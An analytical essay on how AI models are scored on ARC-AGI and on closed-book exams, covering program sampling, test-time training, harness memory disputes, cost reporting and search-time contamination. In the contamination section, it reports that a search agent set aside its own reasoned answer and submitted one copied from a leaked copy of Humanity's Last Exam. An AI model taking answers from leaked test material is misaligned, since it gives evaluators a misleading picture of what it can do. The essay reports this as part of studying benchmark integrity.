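In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had a language model write the programs instead. He explained the method in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024):

1. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as text, along with several worked examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles.
2. GPT-4o reasoned about the rule and wrote a Python program to carry it out. It did this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
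3. A computer ran every program on the example grids. Greenblatt's software took the 12 most promising failures, showed GPT-4o what they had produced and asked for corrections, which added about 3,000 programs.
4. The programs that got all the examples right then voted on the answer for the new grid, and the three most popular answers went in as the three attempts.

Greenblatt's method solved 50 percent of 100 puzzles chosen at random from the public evaluation set. Without corrections, it solved 37 percent. He estimated that reaching 50 percent with his best prompt and no corrections would have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle.

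A little probability shows why such a wasteful method works. Suppose GPT-4o writes a correct program for some puzzle with probability *p*. As with Tao's team of six students, the chance that at least one of *n* independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.001, a single try almost always fails. With 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one correct program is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

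| Chance that one program is right | 1 program | 100 programs | 1,000 programs | 8,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 55% |

Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points to the score. The table suggests that the gain was steady because puzzles differ enormously in difficulty. Even when the easier ones are almost certain to be solved, another doubling brings a harder group within reach.

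The example grids let the system pick out a correct program from among the 8,000. In the red-and-blue puzzle, a program that moves the red cell three places to the right passes the first example but fails the second. Programs very rarely match by luck, because a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. The greater risk is a program with a plausible but wrong rule. For example, a program that slides the red cell right when the blue cell is in the same row, and down when it is in the same column, passes both examples, but on the new grid it sends the red cell to the right-hand edge, away from the blue one. Voting helps with such mistakes as long as GPT-4o writes the right rule more often than any particular wrong one.

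Most tests don't provide this kind of check. A problem in the MATH dataset comes without solved examples of the same rule, so Minerva could only use majority voting to choose among its answers and couldn't filter out wrong ones first.

### Disagreement over Greenblatt's result

Greenblatt first presented his 50 percent as a clear improvement on a record of 34 percent. Readers pointed out that the 34 percent came from the private puzzles, and that the system behind it had scored at least 52 percent on the public ones. He agreed and said he wouldn't have claimed a record had he known. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run contests on the test, then introduced a third set of "semi-private" puzzles for systems that rely on outside companies' models. Greenblatt's method took first place on this set, and ARC Prize put its score at 43 percent with 2,048 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o's training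 data may well have included the public puzzles, but that could not have given it the answers to the semi-private ones.

The result's implications for language models were harder to settle. Chollet had argued that the models don't learn anything while answering a question. Greenblatt replied that three claims could not all be true: that a score of 50 percent requires at least a little learning on each puzzle, that picking the best of several thousand programs isn't learning, and that language models never learn while answering. He rejected the last one. If the method worked mainly because of selection, he argued, it should also work with thousands of random Python programs, and it obviously would not.

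The numbers from the 2020 contest support him. With 50 operations, 8,000 random guesses would cover less than 0.003 percent of the five-step sequences, so GPT-4o must have narrowed the possibilities a great deal before selection began. But GPT-4o scored only about 5 percent on its own, so most of the points came from the search, which would have found nothing without the model's proposals.

Chollet readily accepted the result on those terms. He called the method program synthesis, in which a neural network narrows the search to a promising region of possible programs and exact checking tests the programs there. He had long recommended this combination. One reader was less impressed, because a person had studied the puzzles and designed the procedure, and GPT-4o had carried out only part of it.

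Greenblatt partly shared that worry. He had spent six days getting from the basic idea to 50 percent, and he thought such effort could greatly improve the score without helping on more realistic tasks, so he considered ARC-AGI a poor measure of progress toward AI that could speed up research. He also noted that he had used more than 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as earlier entrants, whose methods might have improved with that much.

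### Training on a puzzle's own examples

GPT-4o's weights stayed the same from one puzzle to the next. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, adjusted a model's weights separately for every puzzle. They first trained Llama 3, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, on a large number of artificial puzzles. The test then went as follows:

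1. The system takes one of the puzzle's examples, hides its "after" grid and treats it as a question, with the remaining examples as guidance. A puzzle with three examples yields three practice questions.
2. It flips and rotates the grids, swaps colours and reorders the examples, which turns these into as many as 250 practice questions.
3. It trains a small set of extra weights on them and uses those weights for this puzzle only.
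4. The adjusted model answers several flipped or rotated versions of the real question. The system turns the answers back to the original orientation, takes a vote and submits the two most popular.

Together, training on each puzzle and the vote raised the score on the 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. A better starting model raised it to 53.0 percent, and adding program search raised it to 61.9 percent, about the same as the average person's 60.2 percent. On the semi-private puzzles, the combined system's score fell to 47.5 percent. Test-time training and answering took about seven minutes per puzzle on one Nvidia A100 processor.

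The method resembles dynamic evaluation, which also changes weights during a test, but here the training material is part of the question. Learning a new rule from three examples is very close to what Chollet set out to measure. The artificial puzzles fit his definition less well, because his 2019 guidelines said that developers shouldn't be able to generate unlimited practice material. Akyürek and colleagues had collected more than 6,000 puzzle-generating programs written by language models.

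A tiny system called CompressARC does without any of this preparation. Its 76,000 weights start at random values, and it trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes on a single gaming processor. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20 percent of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Icecuber's program scored about the same on the private puzzles, but CompressARC needed neither a library of operations nor practice puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe training at test time as another way to search for a program, with the program stored in the network's weights.

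### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, OpenAI had ARC Prize test a preview of o3, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The preview scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5 percent with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

Chollet, who wrote that analysis, called o3 a genuine breakthrough and said that brute force alone didn't explain the result. He doubted that it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning while another model judged which were promising. He regarded each chain as a program written in ordinary language.

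The token counts give some support to his view that repetition wasn't the main cause. Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the larger run used more attempts of about the same length. Multiplying the attempts by 171 added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 per doubling, roughly half of Greenblatt's gain per doubling. Six attempts were enough to reach most of the score, so most of it came from whatever happened within each chain.

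Two things make the result hard to interpret. First, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. This broke no rule, because Chollet had intended those puzzles for practice. But ARC Prize couldn't tell how much the training had helped, because it had no version of o3 that hadn't been trained on them. Second, OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it released to the public was a different version.

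The result also bears on the argument about program synthesis. A reader of Greenblatt's post had proposed that if a model scored well just by reading the puzzles and returning answers, it would disprove the claim that language models need a separate program checker. As far as outsiders could tell, o3 did this. Chollet extended the term "program search" to include reasoning in English, but he acknowledged that a computer can run a Python program on the example grids and compare the results exactly, while a chain of reasoning has to be judged by another model, which may judge wrongly.

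### Cost beside score

| Method | Public evaluation puzzles | Hidden puzzles | Computing per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, 2020 | – | about 20% (private) | Within contest limits |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 50% | 43% (semi-private) | About 8,000 programs (public), 2,048 (semi-private) |
| Akyürek and colleagues, 2024 | 61.9% | 47.5% (semi-private) | About 7 minutes on one processor, plus program search |
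| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 82.8% | 75.7% (semi-private) | $26 (semi-private) |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 91.5% | 87.5% (semi-private) | $4,560 (semi-private) |

By the end of 2024, a score on ARC-AGI-1 meant little unless readers knew how much computing it took. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on one computing budget and 87.5 percent on a larger one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the better result cost roughly 900 times as much as human work. ARC Prize therefore began to require cost figures with every result. Its leaderboard plots each system's score against its cost per puzzle and leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

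Dollars are an awkward unit for this because the figure depends on which prices are used. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the six-attempt run on the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for that run because the organization later recalculated costs with the prices of other OpenAI models.

Cost per puzzle also doesn't measure efficiency as Chollet defined it in 2019. He was mainly concerned with how much knowledge and experience a system needs to acquire a skill, and he treated computing efficiency separately. A company could spend heavily to train a model on similar puzzles and then solve each new one for a few cents. The cost axis would reflect Greenblatt's thousands of programs but not that company's training data.

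### ARC-AGI-2 and the scores in 2026

ARC-AGI-2 came out in early 2025 with the same format and more complicated rules. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the first version. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle. The best entry in that year's Kaggle contest scored 24 percent and cost 20 cents per puzzle.

The designers had tried to remove puzzles that brute force could solve, but they kept the solved examples that let a system check its own programs. A company called Poetiq took advantage of this in late 2025. According to The Decoder, its software has a language model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the output and has the model fix any errors. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31 to 54 percent, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. When someone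 objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI, Poetiq answered that the solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was built for general use.

Models later reached higher scores at much lower prices. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. This slightly beat o3's best result at less than a six-thousandth of the cost. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists ten results since June that tie at 98.5 percent on the older test, so it can no longer separate the leading models.

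At 67 cents per puzzle, a model can't be making a thousand long attempts as o3 did. The improvement must come mostly from what the models learned in training, which could mean better reasoning, more familiarity with this kind of puzzle, or both. Chollet and colleagues found signs of familiarity when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. They concluded that its training data included a lot of ARC material. They believe models can now overfit to the test without having seen the hidden puzzles, because the public ones are so similar. They couldn't say how much this raises scores or whether developers do it on purpose.

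*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to the whole approach, that a definition of intelligence tied this closely to one class of abstract puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Results from July 2026 offer some support for this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grid puzzles with interactive games.

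## ARC-AGI-3 and memory between moves

GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent in games from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026 with 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. Nothing moves while the player thinks. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

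In a game called cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen by turning the container the right way before dipping it. Anyone who presses the keys a few times will see the container turn, but it takes longer to realize that the picture is the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

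### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try each game once, without preparation. For each level, it took the median number of actions among those who completed it as the human baseline, *h*. An AI that needs *a* actions earns

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

up to a maximum of 115 percent. Later levels count for more, so level 6 has six times the weight of level 1. A game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed.

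Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level of a six-level game, and an AI completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 1/4 and 1/16, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/16) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 8 percent

Solving the same three levels in as few moves as a human would have earned 29 percent. An AI can therefore solve half the levels and still score only 8 percent because it wasted many moves.

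Private reasoning and running code don't count as actions. The metric is meant to track how much experience of a new game a player needs, regardless of how much computing goes into each move. Greenblatt's approach of trying thousands of programs would score very badly if every try were a move in the game.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. But the figures in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to only 145 completed games in 342 attempts on the public set, or 42 percent.

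### The low scores of spring 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best verified score was still only 1.5 percent at the end of June.

In May, ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their failures to poor reasoning. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models noticed what a key did without understanding how the game worked, mistook games for Tetris or Frogger, and learned little from the levels they won. Opus cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push objects, and it never recovered.

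Later evidence suggests that the models had trouble with the grids themselves as well as with reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games with short strings of text in place of the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on ARC Prize's hidden games, cleared every level of all five, although the copies were inexact because some of the original puzzles are spatial. A short string is easier to interpret than 4,096 coloured cells and takes up much less room in the record of past moves that a model can see.

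### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI blamed that record for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* examined the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game.

Sol reasons privately before it replies. ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning after every move and kept only the visible reply, so Sol kept a plan only if it had written the plan in its reply. Suppose Sol works out that it should turn the container twice and then dip it. If its reply contains only the first turn and a brief comment, it has to work out the remaining steps again on the next move.

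The harness also discarded the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that limit fits only about 42 full grids, and some games last for hundreds of moves. A model could lose both its reasoning about an early discovery and the moves that led to it.

OpenAI reran Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's recordings that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

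OpenAI argued that its models should be tested with the settings it uses to train them and sell them to customers. ARC Prize's human testing supports this. Its policy is to give people and AI as nearly the same procedure as possible, and the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves. In Lovett's terms, remembering one's own reasoning looks like an access skill here, because the test is supposed to measure how well a player learns an unfamiliar game.

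### ARC Prize's defence

ARC Prize had good reasons to keep its harness simple. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. A harness can evidently contain its designer's insight into particular games. ARC Prize also released a small working version of Block's lookup machine, a program that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human moves.

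Using one interface for every company lets readers compare their models without wondering whose engineers wrote the better harness. The model could also keep notes, since ARC Prize told it in the prompt that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of learning a game, and a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help to do it.

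This is a good defence against harnesses built for the test, but a weaker one against settings that any OpenAI customer can switch on. Chollet accepted the distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general-purpose settings available to everyone. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

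A uniform interface can also be unfair. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the harness limited Sol more than Claude, and equally able models would have scored differently even though the rules looked the same for both.

The Decoder's headline comparison is also flawed because Sol's 38.3 percent came from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent came from hidden ones. On the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones, so its adapted score would probably have been lower on the hidden games too.

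### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the hidden games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra keep its hidden reasoning between requests and summarize long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort.

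| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Reasoning effort changed the Standard score by as much as 45 points but the adapter score by only about three, partly because scores of 97 percent or more have almost no room to rise. Even so, Astra's worst result with the adapter was 34 points above its best without it. A model that keeps its conclusions only has to reach each one once, so it probably needs less reasoning per move.

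The top row doesn't quite fit this explanation. With reasoning turned off, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to keep, but the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. The summaries of earlier play may account for most of that gain. ARC Prize didn't test the two memory features separately, and OpenAI also reported a single score for both in July.

Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, which is also odd. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may have played a part. Or a model without private reasoning may work through the problem in its reply, which the harness keeps.

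More reasoning made the adapter runs cheaper, presumably because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner. At the same reasoning effort, the Standard runs cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the adapter runs. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens. But the adapter run that scored 99.9 percent still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's published policy.

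ARC Prize decided to publish both scores and label each one. The Standard score is for comparing models that have to manage their own notes through the same minimal interface. The adapter score is for judging how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, but the adapter score is more relevant to someone choosing a model to use, because customers get those memory features too.

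Many news reports soon set Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent, although Astra had the adapter and Sol did not. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admitted that its own coverage had done this and said the proper comparison was Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. The headline overcorrects, because the harness alone can't account for Astra's score. Sol had much the same memory features on the public games and reached only 38.3 percent.

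### Memory and code

Other teams gave models both memory and the ability to write and run code, and their scores were higher still. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that works as follows:

1. The model studies the grid and decides which shapes are objects and what might change about them.
2. It writes the game's rules as a program that predicts what each move will do.
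3. It compares the program's predictions with the recorded moves and corrects the rules where they disagree.
4. It looks for a winning sequence of moves inside the program and then plays that sequence in the real game.

The last step can greatly reduce the number of actions, because only moves in the real game count and the model can first try a thousand moves in its own copy. A person has to do the same planning mentally.

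With Schema, Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games. It had scored 13.3 percent on the official harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's memory settings, so memory added 25 points and Schema another 57. The 57 points probably overstate what code contributed, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning effort to rerun the games on which Sol had scored below 80, and kept the better result. Schema also supplies a procedure for studying a game, so some of the gain may come from that procedure rather than from running code.

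Most coding harnesses also give the model extra memory. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for building AI agents, reported 99.95 percent for Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent on the official harness. The Strands harness saved every board to a file that the model could search, and let the model write and run Python. A result like this can't show how much of the gain came from the code and how much from the searchable record. OpenAI's July experiment is more useful for separating the two because it added memory without code.

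ARC Prize also tried Astra in a coding sandbox called PRO-LONG. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then others to handle combat and moving guards and to check its predictions against the board. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is sensible, but Astra had also done well without code, reaching 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize doesn't let models run code in its official tests by default.

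A harness feature can also become part of the product. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted in the spring that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would move behind the companies' own interfaces, as step-by-step reasoning had with OpenAI's o1. Outsiders can't see what happens behind those interfaces, so a rule against added tools covers only what the tester adds, and the tested "model" may already include software that used to count as a harness.

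### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize guessed that action efficiency would keep separating people from AI, because even an AI that could finish a game would need to explore much more than a person. Early results fit this guess. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored widely to try to come across a solution. It scored 12.58 percent.

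Astra's results proved the guess wrong. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to figure it out and then play about as efficiently as people. Brute-force methods still waste moves. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and used 64.1 percent fewer actions than the baseline on the public games, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

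The human baseline has some weaknesses. ARC Prize paid its testers a bonus for finishing a game, however many actions they used, and trying a key is often easier than planning ahead. Testers who were trying to save moves might have set a harder standard. Some baselines also rest on very few people, such as the last level of the public game sp80, which only two of the 12 people who tried the game completed. But these weaknesses would have to be large to explain a gap of about half the actions on levels from 55 different games.

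Familiarity with similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that a company could raise its score by training a model on many such games, without improving the model's other abilities. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this strategy more difficult, but results from either harness can't show what a model was trained on.

By November, the choice of harness also affected which company came first. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the Standard harness and 100 percent on the one adapted for OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the Standard harness. Anthropic's model therefore led by almost nine points on the Standard harness, where both models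 had to rely on their own notes.

ARC Prize's *Results* ranks the two models in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. The page gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. In its ARC-AGI-3 column, OpenAI's models appear to rise from 7.78 percent in July to 99.95 percent in September and 100 percent in November. The corresponding scores on the Standard harness were 7.8, 62.7 and 70.3 percent.

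## Closed-book exams taken with web access

The memory features in ARC-AGI-3 let a model keep conclusions it reached itself. A model with web access can also use conclusions other people have published. This matters most on closed-book tests, whose designers assumed a model would answer from what it learned in training. SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are three of the best known, and web search affects each differently.

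### What the three exams were built to test

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions, all answerable from information that existed before the end of 2023. A question might ask what year a little-known chemist won a medal. A model without web access has to remember the year, so the score reflects how many obscure facts it has retained. Web access lets the model search for the chemist's name and read the year off a page instead.

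Suppose a search finds the answer to 90 percent of the questions, whatever the model remembers. A model that remembers 20 percent of the facts then scores 92 percent, and one that remembers 60 percent scores 96 percent. The exam used to measure recall but now mostly measures lookup, and a 40-point difference between the models has shrunk to four points, much as the calculator shrank the differences between people in the first section's arithmetic test.

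GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, has 448 multiple-choice science questions that are meant to stay hard for someone with a search engine because answering them takes an expert's reasoning. If the design works, web access should make little difference to scores.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts, that range from classics to quantum chemistry and sometimes include images, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Some questions depend on a rare piece of knowledge and others on a long chain of reasoning, so a web search could supply the whole answer, part of it or nothing useful.

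### Grok 4's three scores

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Scientific American reported that the model scored 25.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 38.6 percent with them. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents on the same problem, scored 44.4 percent.

The 13.2-point gain from tools can't all be credited to web search. The chart in xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) labels the runs "with Python and Internet tools", and the published scores don't separate the points gained by looking things up from those gained by calculation. The 5.8 points that Heavy added came from using more agents, which is more like Tao's team of six students than like better access to reference material.

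xAI also announced that Heavy was the first model to pass 50 percent, but that score of 50.7 percent came from the questions without images. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* complains that people often mix text-only scores with scores on the full exam, and that most leaderboards leave out models with tools. Even specialists make the first mistake. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, set Heavy's 50.7 percent beside Grok 4's 25.4 percent to illustrate the effect of web search, although the two scores differ in tools, number of agents and set of questions.

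Other models gained much less from tools at the time. In the table below, the scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 come from *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. The 2026 scores come from R&D World (2026), except Claude Fable 5.1's, which Vellum copied from Anthropic's announcement.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 21% | 24.9% | 4 |
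| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Grok 4 led Gemini by 3.8 points without tools and by 11.7 with them. xAI had trained Grok 4 to choose its own search queries and run code, so the larger lead partly reflects skill with tools, which is useful but isn't what the exam was meant to measure.

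By 2026, the best models scored higher without tools than Grok 4 Heavy had with them, so tools can't explain most of the progress since 2025. Tools also improve the strongest models' scores less than they used to. These models may already know more of what they would have looked up, or the web may not help with the questions they still miss. Anthropic's recent models score so close together with tools that Vellum considers their scores without tools more informative.

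"With tools" also covers more than it did in 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's model card, lists web search, code execution and regular compaction of a long history among the tools that Mythos Preview had. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from a page about the exam. This rule is strict because the model might have solved the question anyway. xAI's announcement mentions no such check, so part of the difference between Grok 4's gain and later gains may come from stricter testing.

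Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, has chosen to keep the exam closed-book. In October 2026, it replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its overall index with a refined version of 1,000 questions, which models answer without tools (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, which separates two abilities that the original total combined. The previous month, Artificial Analysis had dropped GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA questions, because models were scoring too close to the maximum.

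### Copies of the test on the web

Anthropic's precautions address search-time contamination, in which a web search during a test returns material derived from the test itself. Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI named the problem in August 2025. They ran three search agents from Perplexity (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on all three exams.

Their software recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved. It flagged a question if one of those addresses belonged to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and contained the exam's name. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on the site had restricted access. But other users had uploaded copies with answers that anyone could open, and some of them had removed the marker text that helps developers keep the questions out of training data.

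On Humanity's Last Exam, each of the three agents retrieved an uploaded copy of the dataset for about 3.4 percent of the questions (80 to 86). The rate was about 1 percent on SimpleQA and between 1.9 and 4.2 percent on GPQA. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in the uploaded dataset and submitted that one instead.

Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the flagged questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran those questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15 percent, which is much better evidence that the copies had helped, since the questions were the same both times.

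The GPQA results show why the second comparison was necessary. The agents did no better on the flagged questions than on the others, which suggested that the copies had no effect. But when Han and colleagues blocked the site, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the flagged questions. Those questions were apparently harder for it, which had hidden the benefit of finding the answers.

The effect on an agent's total score was small. If accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on 3.4 percent of the questions, the total for Humanity's Last Exam fell by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small leaks still matter on a test where models score close together, and note that o3 was only 2.2 points ahead of OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. Half a point could change the ranking of two models with closer scores than these, but it is a small fraction of what the agents gained from searching.

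Contamination also depends on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Two equally capable models could therefore have access to different amounts of leaked material.

### Five search conditions

To find out where the rest of the gain came from, Han and colleagues ran the full exams under five conditions, using the filters that Perplexity offers its customers.

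| Condition | What the agent could search | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | The score as a company would normally report it |
| No search | Nothing | What the model can do from memory and reasoning |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except that site | How much the score depends on that site |
| Hugging Face only | Nothing except that site | The most that the site could contribute alone |
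| Date cutoff | Pages from before the exam's release | How much the score depends on pages that could contain the exam |

With the default settings, Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam as it did without search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. GPQA scores hardly changed between conditions, and Han and colleagues concluded that the models could answer most GPQA questions without the web. The flat scores don't quite prove that the questions are Google-proof, because a model that can already answer most of them has little to gain from search.

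Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA modestly, by far less than turning off search did. Most of the gain from search was not traced to leaked copies. Even with the date cutoff, which should have excluded every copy of the exam, the agents did much better than without search. Much of what they found must have been ordinary information that people had published for other reasons.

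Scores with the date cutoff were still lower than with the default settings, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. Pages published after an exam's release include copies, discussions and papers that quote its questions, so some of this difference probably comes from contamination that the search for Hugging Face addresses missed. But the cutoff also excludes new pages unrelated to the exam, and it can let through undated pages because it relies on the dates that pages list.

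The remaining gain does not come from leaked answers, but on SimpleQA it still reflects lookup instead of recall. Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on exams built for searching, such as BrowseComp, and warn against using closed-book exams to judge what a model can do online.

### Three grades of leakage in medical exams

A page's address doesn't show whether the agent found an answer there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at what the pages contained and distinguished three grades of leakage:

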